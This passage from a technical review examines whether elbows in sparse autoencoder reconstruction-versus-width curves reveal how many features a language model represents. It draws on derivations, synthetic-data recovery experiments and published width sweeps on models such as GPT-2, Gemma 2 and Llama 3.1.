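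### Which regime applies to real models

Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of the manifolds. As a clue, they ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate and measured how fast the frequency falls with rank. The slopes were −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, which they read as an α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

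This reading conflicts with their own definition, under which the slope is −(1+α). The measured slopes would then give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. With a negative α, frequencies fall too slowly for the loss to follow the model's power law, and the number of discovered features would grow as fast as the width. Neither reading is reliable, though, because the frequencies are those of latents, not features. If 50 latents tile one common manifold, each may activate rarely, and the ranking would show 50 rare items where the model has one common feature.

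Latents that tile a small manifold should also point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle, the similarity between neighbours is 0.97. Michaud and colleagues did not find that a large share of latents in Gemma Scope SAEs had neighbours this close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 such latents, but in the one they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each was dead. An SAE trained on an image model had many more close pairs, which could be tiling or duplication.

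Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, cast doubt on this kind of test. They took three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and found that cosine similarity could not group them correctly, but statistics on which latents activate together could. This weakens the Gemma Scope evidence but doesn't cancel it. Three latents can share a manifold without pointing in similar directions, but thousands of latents on a circle would have to lie close together.

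The main question for Bhalla and colleagues was how SAEs represent manifolds. They distinguish three possibilities:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and activates together for every point on it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, with little overlap.
- In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

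They trained SAEs of five designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and studied concepts such as age, temperature and the year. For each concept, they selected latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the group explained as it grew. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, which indicates dilution. For the year, some latents responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

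So real SAEs do not settle on the compact solution that made the toy curves flatten early, but this does not imply runaway tiling. Estimating β requires measuring how a manifold's loss falls as the SAE gets wider, and Bhalla and colleagues compared only two expansion factors, 8 and 16. In their tests on synthetic manifolds, capture also depended on the number of active latents. It was best with about four and got worse with fewer or more. Two width curves for the same layer could therefore reflect different ways of representing the same manifold if their L0 differs.

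### How a smooth curve acquires an elbow

An elbow detector will return a width even when the curve is a power law, which has no special width. The following derivation shows which width it returns. It uses an exponent of 0.5 for illustration and does not describe any particular model.

Suppose the error at width *m* is *c* + *Am*^(−α), where *c* is a constant floor, and a researcher tests widths from *a* to *b*. A detector in the style of Kneedle picks the point farthest below the chord that joins the curve's two ends. At that point the curve is parallel to the chord, so the two slopes are equal:

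$$-\alpha A\,m^{-(1+\alpha)} = -\frac{A\,(a^{-\alpha} - b^{-\alpha})}{b-a}$$

Cancelling *A* and solving for *m* gives the location of the elbow:

$$m^{*} = \left[\frac{\alpha\,(b-a)}{a^{-\alpha} - b^{-\alpha}}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

The floor *c* and the scale *A* cancel because *c* raises the curve and the chord equally and *A* stretches both equally. If one layer's SAEs left 5% of the variance unexplained and another's left 50%, their elbows would still be in the same place, given the same exponent and range of widths.

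Many researchers plot width on a logarithmic axis, which changes the chord and so moves the elbow. The same argument then gives

$$m^{*} = \left[\frac{\alpha \ln(b/a)}{a^{-\alpha} - b^{-\alpha}}\right]^{1/\alpha}$$

The table shows both elbows for α = 0.5 when the smallest width is 1,000. The last column gives the width a detector would choose on ordinary axes if the researcher tested only widths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on.

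| Largest width | Elbow, ordinary axes | Elbow, logarithmic width axis | Choice among doubled widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 4,600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| 64,000 | 10,900 | 5,600 | 8,000 |
| 256,000 | 26,400 | 8,700 | 32,000 |

Three researchers could study the same layer, find the same power law, and report 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 features because their computing budgets allowed different maximum widths. The elbow also depends on the minimum width. With a maximum of 64,000, raising the minimum from 1,000 to 4,000 moves the elbow on ordinary axes from 10,900 to about 18,600.

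The exponent α, which does depend on the data, has less influence on the elbow's position. For widths from 1,000 to 64,000, the elbow on ordinary axes is at 13,300 when α is 0.2 and at 8,000 when α is 1. When α is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of *ab*, so an error curve of 1/*k* starting at *k* = 1 has its elbow at the square root of the largest *k* tried.

If the data has 10,000 equally common features, the curve has a real corner, and the point farthest from the chord is at 10,000 for any range of widths that extends past that number on both sides. A researcher can therefore test an elbow by extending the sweep. An elbow that moves outward as the largest width increases is suspect. One that doesn't move could still have another cause, such as dead latents.

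### The bend that an error floor adds

The elbow of a pure power law disappears on log-log axes, because the logarithm of *Am*^(−α) is log *A* − α log *m*, a straight line in log *m*. A log-log plot is therefore better for finding real structure, but only if the error approaches zero as *m* grows.

A constant floor bends the line. Write *R* for the reducible error *Am*^(−α), the part that extra width can remove. The slope on log-log axes is then

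$$-\alpha\,\frac{R}{R + c}$$

On log-log axes, the curve's slope is close to −α while the reducible error *R* is much larger than the floor, half as steep when the two are equal, and nearly zero when *R* is much smaller. For example, if the floor is 0.1, the reducible error at 1,000 latents is 0.3, and α = 0.5, the two are equal at 9,000 latents. This point depends on the size of the floor and is not evidence that there are 9,000 features.

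The bend is gradual, so the range of widths still affects where a detector places the elbow. For sweeps that start at 1,000 latents and end at 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000, the point farthest from the chord is at about 4,100, 8,100 and 14,800 latents, respectively. Logarithmic axes reduce this shift in this example but do not eliminate it.

A floor also makes the exponent look smaller than it is. Between 16,000 and 64,000 latents, the example's error falls from 0.175 to 0.1375. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 0.17, although the true exponent is 0.5. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) derives the general correction, which accounts for most of the difference in apparent exponents at three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

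They also propose that the error has a floor because a few active latents can only produce points in a flat space, while a manifold may curve away from it. To test this, they generated 150 synthetic manifolds of varying dimension and curvature and trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 exactly flat manifolds almost perfectly. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width.

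The experiment by Zaher and colleagues supports their claim that curvature leaves an error that extra width removes only slowly over the range they could train. On a plot, this error looks like a floor and produces the same bend. They also make the stronger claim that some of the error would remain even with unlimited latents. That is hard to accept, because Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE that needs only one active latent.

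Running out of features would bend a log-log curve downward. If a finite list of features explained everything, the error would approach zero near the end of the list, and its logarithm would fall steeply. If the error had a floor above zero, the curve would level off after that drop. A curve that steepens and then levels off would therefore be better evidence of a finite number of features than one that only levels off.

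### What carries over from k-means

K-means can be seen as an extreme case of a sparse dictionary. *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) describes its centres as a dictionary in which each point uses a single entry. The paper shows that with *k* centres, the error for data on a *d*-dimensional manifold falls at least as fast as *k*^(−2/*d*), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. A manifold with no groups therefore gives a smooth k-means curve, as tiling does in the allocation model.

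This rate also suggests which manifolds could cause runaway tiling. If an SAE uses one latent at a time on a manifold, β for the reconstruction error should be about 2/*d*. With α = 0.5, runaway tiling would then occur only on manifolds with more than four dimensions. If small groups of latents form flat patches instead, β rises to about 4/*d* and the threshold to eight dimensions. These exponents are much larger than the 0.05 that Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres, probably because they measured the total loss, which includes a sparsity penalty that never reaches zero and so sets a lower limit on the loss.

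Canas and colleagues also examined the error on new data, which can start to rise when there are few training points because extra centres fit chance patterns in the sample. The number of centres that minimises their error bound grows with the size of the sample. On a ten-dimensional manifold, a hundred times as much data raises this number almost sevenfold, although the data still have no groups. For k-means, the minimum of a held-out error curve is therefore no more reliable than an elbow for counting groups.

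Other parts of the comparison with k-means fail because features can combine. Twenty independent on-or-off features have about a million combinations. K-means would need a centre for each one to reconstruct the data exactly, whereas an SAE needs only 20 latents. Even a correct count of clusters would therefore not give the number of features.

Combining directions also changes what to expect from structureless data. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, study vectors with no preferred direction in *n* dimensions, which the best dictionary of *M* directions must approximate using *k* of them at a time. Their method picks the best single direction, subtracts its contribution, and then approximates what is left with the same dictionary. Each step multiplies the squared error by about *M*^(−2/*n*), so after *k* steps the remaining error is about

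$$M^{-2k/n}$$

With *k* = 1, this matches the k-means rate. Each additional active latent makes the curve steeper. In 512 dimensions, doubling the dictionary removes about 0.3% of the error with one active latent, but 8% with 32. By the same formula, a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 32 active leaves 25% of the error, so an ideal dictionary of that size would explain 75% of the variance in pure noise. These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof requires dictionaries that grow exponentially with the dimension, which makes them far larger than any practical SAE's.

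A tiny total drop in error is a sign of a spurious k-means elbow in high dimensions, but it is a less dependable warning for SAEs with many active latents. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise had an exponent of 0.04, about half of what Jeong and Kim's formula predicts for the 32 active latents used. Even at that slow rate, widening the SAE from 1,000 to 64,000 latents would remove 15% of the remaining error, and a detector on linear axes would report an elbow at about 14,800 latents.

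## Tests on synthetic activations with known features

Researchers can check whether an SAE has found the right features by building the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions and make each sample by adding up a few of them picked at random, so they know exactly how many features the data contains and can compare the SAE's latents with the chosen directions. No published study seems to have run an elbow detector on such data and checked its answer against the true number of features. Several studies have measured whether an SAE of the right width finds the features, which the elbow rule depends on.

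### An early search for the right width

In 2022, a team at the AI company Conjecture tried to find the right width of an SAE without using the known answer. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, recaps this work and adds a second round of it from early 2023. In the first round, the team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and switched on about five in each sample, with some directions active more often than others. They then trained many SAEs with different widths and values of the penalty coefficient λ.

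Their score was the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, it takes the latent that points in the most similar direction, and then it averages those similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_{j}\,\cos(d_j, f_g)$$

Here *f*₁ to *f*_G are the true features and the *d*ⱼ are the latents' directions. With two features, if one has a latent pointing exactly along it and the other's closest latent has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.9. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19 in this space. Surplus and duplicate latents do not lower the score, so a dictionary that is far too wide can still score well.

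With a suitable penalty, the SAEs recovered nearly all the features at widths from one to eight times the true number, and the score declined only slowly as the width grew. This helps a researcher who just wants enough latents, but it is less useful for counting features, because an SAE with 4,096 latents did almost as well as one with 512.

A penalty λ of about 0.03 to 0.3 worked at the true width, but wider SAEs needed a larger one. This was partly because the loss averaged the hidden values over all latents instead of summing them, as a reader suspected and the team confirmed. Doubling the width therefore halved the penalty on each latent, which can make L0 drift in a width sweep at a fixed λ.

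The team also warned that when the penalty is too weak, an SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still recover the features poorly. Another reader's one-feature example helps explain why. If the feature has strength 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the hidden value, the best hidden value is 1.5. This leaves a squared error of 0.25 even though the latent points in exactly the right direction. Weakening the penalty reduces this error, but it also lets the SAE spread an activation over more latents than there are active features.

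Three signals identified good settings on the synthetic data without using the true features:

- **Dead latents.** Almost none appeared while the width was at or below the true number of features. The largest SAE with the strongest penalty and no dead latents had exactly 512.
- **Flat regions of loss.** As λ increased, the reconstruction error and the penalty term each stayed level for a while before changing abruptly. Recovery was high where the two level stretches overlapped.
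- **Agreement between widths.** A dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so the team compared each dictionary with the wider ones. Similarity peaked when the smaller dictionary had the right width and penalty.

None of these is an elbow in the reconstruction curve. The flat regions are the most similar, but they appear as λ changes, and the team found them harder to use for choosing a width.

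The signals were much less clear on activations from a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. No latents died even at a width of 102,400, which the team took as very weak evidence of more than 100,000 features. The similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, although random directions would have given only 0.10 to 0.14. The combined loss dropped sharply at a width of around 1,024, and someone looking for an elbow might have stopped there. But the activations also had 1,024 dimensions, and a dictionary needs at least that many latents to span the space, so the drop may reflect the dimension of the layer rather than the number of features.

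For the second round, Sharkey and colleagues used a far smaller language model and synthetic data with eight features per dimension instead of two. The plots for the two kinds of data now looked much more alike, and the team suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* "very, very tentatively" estimates that the 64-neuron layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features. After labelling a subset of the latents, the team estimated that about 600 were easy to name. That figure is compatible with the first, but it counts latents, so it is not an independent count of the model's features. The team had also stopped using the flat regions of loss, partly because full and partial recovery looked too similar in those plots.

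Tristan Hume, whose group at Anthropic was working on the same method at the time, responded to the 2022 results by saying that the group had clear elbows in the loss for synthetic data but had not found any for real data. This is the closest thing to a direct report on the elbow rule for SAEs, though it is a passing remark with no plot. It fits the allocation model. In that model, the curve has a visible corner only if the features are similarly common, and Hume's group had only tried synthetic features that were uncorrelated and equally common. It's also possible that the group's dictionaries for real data were too small to reach a corner.

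### The missing false-positive test

Another reader asked the Conjecture team to test the method on data that clearly has few features, such as a mixture of a dozen normal distributions or random points in a square, to see whether it would report many features anyway. The team said they would be curious to see the results, but nobody appears to have published any.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports the closest experiment. It draws on an example where every data point combines one of three shapes with one of five colours. SAEs trained on small data sets like this learned combinations, such as "green circle", instead of the separate properties. This is a false positive in a sense, because there are 15 combinations but only eight properties. However, the data does have features, so this isn't the test the reader wanted.

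A version of the missing test is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a disc, the SAE's offset is at the centre, and only one latent may be active at a time. Each latent reconstructs points along a ray from the centre, and each point's error is its squared distance from the nearest ray. With evenly spaced rays, the unexplained variance is 18% for four latents, 5% for eight, 1.3% for 16 and 0.3% for 32. A detector that picks the point farthest below the chord joining the curve's endpoints would choose eight latents from these widths. If the researcher kept doubling the width up to 128, the detector would choose 16. Both elbows are spurious, because the disc has no features to count.

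If two latents can be active at once, the disc behaves like the circle of varying strength. Its reconstruction curve has a real corner at four latents or fewer, and extending the sweep would not move it. An elbow that stays in the same place when the sweep is extended may therefore depend only on how many dimensions the data has.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

The elbow rule assumes that an SAE with as many latents as features will assign one latent to each feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this under favourable conditions. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. All features were equally common in one data set, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000,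 to imitate the long tail that researchers see in practice.

The tests compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the input by itself.

| Features | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three |
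|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | about 0.67 (other three) | 99.9% | almost none |
| Very unequal | about 0.71 (all four) | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, only three of the 3,200 had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE. All four designs found mainly the most common features when some were more common than others.

The second row is especially strong evidence against using reconstruction as a guide. Under that distribution of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The features found by the TopK SAE therefore accounted for much more of the activity than those found by the other SAEs, but its explained variance was about the same. Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well even when one has found five times as many features as the other.

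An explained variance of 0.71 is also weaker evidence of structure than it seems. Jeong and Kim's rough formula implies that an ideal dictionary of 3,200 directions, using 20 at a time, would reach about 0.96 on pure noise in 100 dimensions. A trained SAE would do worse, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.96 is large enough that it could still reconstruct well with the wrong latents.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They do not expect the advantage to carry over to language models. As with the other designs, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values stayed competitive with fully trained ones on real activations.

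This experiment used a single width, so it cannot show where an elbow would fall in the reconstruction curve. Equally common features are the best case for the elbow rule, but three of the four designs left nearly every feature without a latent even though the width matched the number of features, 3,200. The usual explanation of an elbow, that each feature has its own latent, therefore could not account for one near 3,200 in those designs' curves.

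Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar failure in the older design with a sparsity penalty. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average. In some versions of the data, some features could appear only with a "parent" feature, as "dog" implies "animal". Plascencia trained 3,500 SAEs with 128, 256 or 512 latents and counted a feature as matched if it had its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. No SAE matched all 256 features, and no combination of settings matched more than 4.6% of them on average. Training for twice as long at one of the better settings barely changed the result.

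Reconstruction in the main runs was nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the signal. The typical feature's best latent had a similarity to it of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Random directions would give about 0.34, so the latents were closer to the features than chance would predict but did not match them.

The number of active latents explains how the error could be so low. In the SAEs with 256 latents, about 75 to 123 were active on each input, in a space with only 64 dimensions. That many directions can usually reconstruct any vector, whether or not they correspond to features. Even 128 latents, arranged in opposite pairs along 64 axes, would reconstruct this data exactly. Plascencia does not report the error at each width, but a curve for SAEs like these would probably flatten by 128 latents, which is half the number of features.

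In one comparison with the other settings held fixed, going from 256 latents to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the typical best similarity from 0.57 to 0.71. There was hardly any reconstruction error left to remove by then, so a researcher who stopped at the flat part of the reconstruction curve would have missed this improvement. However, even the wider SAEs missed most of the features.

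The team also used a sparsity penalty in 2022, but recovery was nearly complete then, unlike in these failures. The data sets differ in how crowded they are.

| Experiment | Features per dimension | Active features per 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture team, 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| Plascencia | 4 | 6–13 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 32 | 20 |

Readers of the 2022 results had already objected that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio, and the team agreed that features in real networks probably interfere more strongly. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly all the features in the most crowded data set when they were equally common. The experiments also differ in their penalties and in how strictly they define recovery, so they don't show how much each difference matters.

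### What the wrong L0 does to a width curve

Korznikov and colleagues set L0 to its true value, which nobody knows for a real model. If L0 is too low, the wrong latents give a lower training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this using 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features were correlated, and an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, an SAE built by hand from the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE, whose latents mixed several features, had an error of 2.73.

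They also prove this for two features. For example, suppose feature A appears alone in 40% of activations, B appears alone in 10%, and both appear together in 40%. Both features have strength 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the SAE may use only one of its two latents at a time.

If the latents are A and B, the SAE reconstructs either feature perfectly when only that feature is present. When both are present, it can reconstruct only one, so the squared error is 1. The average error is therefore 0.4.

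Suppose a latent that points halfway between A and B replaces the B latent. The new latent reconstructs the joint activations perfectly. It is wrong only when B appears alone, when it returns half of A and half of B, for a squared error of 0.5. The average error falls to 0.05, an eighth of what it was, but the SAE no longer has a latent for B.

Longer training does not help, because the true solution isn't stable. In a test with five features, two active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized an SAE at the true solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents moved away from it and picked up parts of other features, with a positive sign for features that tended to occur together and a negative sign for features that tended to exclude each other. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

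An L0 that is too high causes mixing as well, though many latents stay correct. *Position* (2025), which argues for SAEs that learn consistent features from run to run, also found the best recovery when the number of active latents matched the true number, eight in that experiment. With too many active latents, an SAE may learn near-duplicates that change from run to run, even when its reconstruction error looks acceptable.

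Neither study plots error against width at several values of L0, so we can only infer how L0 affects the elbow. In the example of shapes and colours, if two latents may be active and we ignore the offset, eight latents reconstruct everything, one for each shape and one for each colour. If only one may be active, the SAE needs 15, one for each combination. The error on the same data would therefore reach zero at eight or 15 latents depending on L0, and only eight is the number of properties.

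With more features, an SAE has many more combinations to learn. Fifty features have 1,225 possible pairs, so an SAE with too low an L0 can keep reducing its error long after it has enough latents for every feature. This should move the bend to the right or smooth it out. Too high an L0 should have the opposite effect, as in Plascencia's data, because so many active latents can reconstruct almost any activation once the dictionary spans the space. The bend would then move toward a width set by the number of dimensions.

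Fixing L0 across a width sweep does not solve this, because the right L0 changes with the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. An L0 of 11 would have suited the SAE with 50 latents but been too high for the one with 25, so no single L0 was right for both. A fair test of the elbow rule therefore has to search over width and L0 together, as the Conjecture team found for width and penalty.

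### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, later built a synthetic data set closer to the scale of a real model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, many occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies like "animal" and "dog". Their recovery score pairs each latent with a different feature, so duplicate latents can no longer all be matched to the same one. But the score averages only over these pairs, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could get a perfect score while missing 12,288 features.

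Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, explained the most variance but were among the worst at recovering the known features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A better encoder can evidently lower the whole reconstruction curve by exploiting the overlap between features.

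Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples could still detect the features from the activations. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with a peak of about 0.88 for the best SAEs. Features are directions in this data, as SAEs assume, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs and how they are trained.

All the benchmark's standard SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The researchers chose this width because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model's unknown number of features. If they are right, no sweep on a language model has reached a width equal to the number of features, and any elbow in those sweeps must have another cause.

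The benchmark would allow a direct test of the elbow rule, because the true number of features is known and their frequencies vary realistically. Training one SAE at the standard width takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. Wider SAEs would take longer, but a sweep from 1,024 to 65,536 latents at several values of L0 would still take far less compute than one on a large language model.

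## Width sweeps on real language models

A width sweep on a real language model can show whether the reconstruction curve has an elbow, and whether that elbow stays in place when researchers test more widths or train for longer. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so the sweep can't show whether the elbow gives the right count. Most published curves fall smoothly, which fits Tristan Hume's remark that his group found no elbows on real data. The sharpest bend in a recent sweep disappeared with more training.

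### Scaling laws from 2024

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, continuing each run until the error stopped improving. They then fitted one formula for the normalised error *L*, given the width *n* and the number of active latents *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term is the reducible error. For any fixed *k* it is a power law in the width, with an exponent of 0.017 + 0.042 ln *k*. This comes to 0.16 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128, so extra width helps more when more latents can be active. The second term is a floor that no width removes, at about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. The formula gives these errors:

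| Width | Error, 32 active | Error, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 65,536 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 262,144 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Each fourfold increase in width reduces reconstruction error by a little less than the one before, and no width stands out as an elbow. A smooth formula has no sharp corner even if the data does, so the evidence against an elbow is Gao and colleagues' finding that a formula of this kind fits their measurements well.

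The floor does bend the curve gently on log-log axes. With these constants, the slope has halved at about 240,000 latents when 32 are active, and at about 80,000 when 128 are active. Both curves describe the same layer of the same model, so the width at which the curve bends can't be the number of features in that layer.

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything. They kept it in their fit because the fit was much worse without it, and they suggest that part of each activation may be unstructured noise, which SAEs learn extremely slowly. Their width exponent was about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations, compared with only 0.04 for Gaussian noise of similar dimension.

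The encoder might also account for some of the error floor. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,072 features, kept the learned directions fixed, and then solved for the best latent values for each input. Explained variance rose from 0.81 to 0.92 for a TopK SAE and from 0.66 to 0.89 for one with a sparsity penalty. If encoders on real activations fall short by similar amounts, some of the error that remains at large widths depends little on the number of latents.

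The joint law also holds only over a limited range. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many latents that were active on a large share of inputs. The error also became much less sensitive to width, as the synthetic experiments suggested it would.

Anthropic's sweeps from the same period gave similar results. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that, on a fixed data set, the loss fell consistently as the width grew, up to several million latents, for transformers of various sizes. That loss is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, so it can fall because the SAE has found a sparser description, even if reconstruction hasn't improved. The team also warns that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, halving the width and doubling the training time changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but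 cut L0 by 30%.

The team's older training recipe, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, often gave a higher loss at large widths, along with many dead or nearly identical latents. In a sweep with that recipe, the curve could have stopped improving beyond some width, and a better recipe would have removed that limit.

### One published curve, doubling by doubling

Papers often show scaling curves only as plots, but *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) lists the numbers for eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The last two columns below are calculated from the reconstruction errors.

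| Width | L0 | Squared error | Saved by doubling | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.631 | 0.259 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.456 | 0.175 | 11% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.331 | 0.125 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.210 | 0.121 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.144 | 0.066 | 5% |

On average, each doubling reduces the error by about 73% as much as the one before. This matches a power law with an exponent of about 0.45 above a floor. The doubling to 49,152 reduces the error by about a fifth more than the power law predicts, the largest deviation of any doubling, but with one SAE per width, this is weak evidence of anything. The curve is probably a little too steep at its left end, because L0 rose from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings, and extra active latents reduce the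 error at any width.

Elbow detection still gives an elbow here, but its location depends on the method. The point farthest below the chord is at 12,288 latents on linear axes and at 6,144 when the width axis is logarithmic. The elbow statistic, applied to the reductions in reconstruction error from successive doublings of width, is highest at 49,152, mainly because the reduction there happens to be slightly large and the next one slightly small.

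The table also shows whether the elbow moves as the sweep is extended, which is the test proposed earlier for smooth curves. If Bussmann and Leask had stopped at 6,144 or 12,288 latents, the chord method on ordinary axes would have chosen 3,072. If they had stopped at 24,576 or 49,152, it would have chosen 6,144. With all eight widths, it chooses 12,288. The elbow moves to larger widths as the sweep is extended, as it does on a pure power law.

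Stopping at 12,288 latents would also miss a further 21% reduction in squared error at 98,304. Bussmann and Leask measured how much of the language model's performance is lost when the SAE's output replaces the real activations, as a share of the loss from replacing them with their mean. That share falls from 4.2% at 12,288 latents to 3.0% at 98,304.

### Sweeps from 2026

The most useful recent sweep varies the amount of training as well as the width. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama 3.1-8B. They wanted to know how many distinct activations an SAE needs, but they also report the best explained variance at each width for three training budgets.

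| Training tokens | 16k latents | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

With the smallest training budget, the three doublings add 2.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who saw only that row would find a clear elbow at 32k latents. With ten times the training, the same doublings add 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points, and the elbow is gone. The extra training raised explained variance by 4.7 points at 128k latents but only 1.4 points at 16k, so the wide SAEs were the most undertrained in the short runs.

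Even the last row may understate how well the widest SAE can reconstruct, because that SAE was still improving between the second and third budgets. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise, but the bend at 32k is probably too large to be noise.

Too little variety in the data can have a similar effect. Filling the 128-million-token budget by repeating just one million distinct activations gave an explained variance on new data of 0.580 at 16k latents, 0.587 at 32k and 0.586 at 64k. The curve stops rising at 32k, but this is due more to the small number of distinct activations than to Llama itself.

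They also fitted a formula with a ceiling, which implies that no width could explain more than 76% with 32 active latents. The corresponding figure from the GPT-4 law is about 80%. Both figures are extrapolations, and the Llama one is based on only four widths.

Zaher and colleagues cover far more layers, fitting curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have only two widths, which is too few to show an elbow. Six layers have up to seven widths, reaching about a million latents. For the three of those layers in the 2B model, correcting for the floor raises the exponents at an L0 of 50 from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40.

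At those six layers, they also tested three alternatives to the power law with a floor. One was a curve with a "soft knee", a gradual transition centred on a particular width. This is the closest these studies come to a formal test for a special width. The power law with a floor, which has no knee, scored best at five of the six layers on a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

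However, their data cleaning makes this comparison weaker than it looks. Before fitting, they removed 19 of 212 measurements that conflicted with the scaling law, including widths where the error rose or began to fall faster. The error would start to fall faster if few features were left to learn, so the cleaning could have removed the evidence that the elbow rule needs. Undertraining is a more likely explanation, since most of the removed points came from the two largest widths and, by their estimate, the SAEs with a million latents received only about a quarter of the training they needed.

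A wider SAE can also do worse than a narrow one. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, Zaher and colleagues found higher error with 128K latents than with 16K at an L0 of 50. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16K and 65K latents on Qwen3-1.7B, with L0 set to 80 or 160. On the outputs of the attention layers, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less reliably at the same L0, and at one early layer their explained variance was unusually low. In principle, a wider SAE could copy the narrow one and leave the extra latents unused, so these results must come from training, and the width where error starts to rise is no better as a count of features than the width where it flattens.

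### What the added latents do

If the argument for the elbow rule holds, new latents should mostly capture missed features before the elbow and split features already captured after it. Bussmann and Leask devised a method called stitching to check this. They add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction improves.

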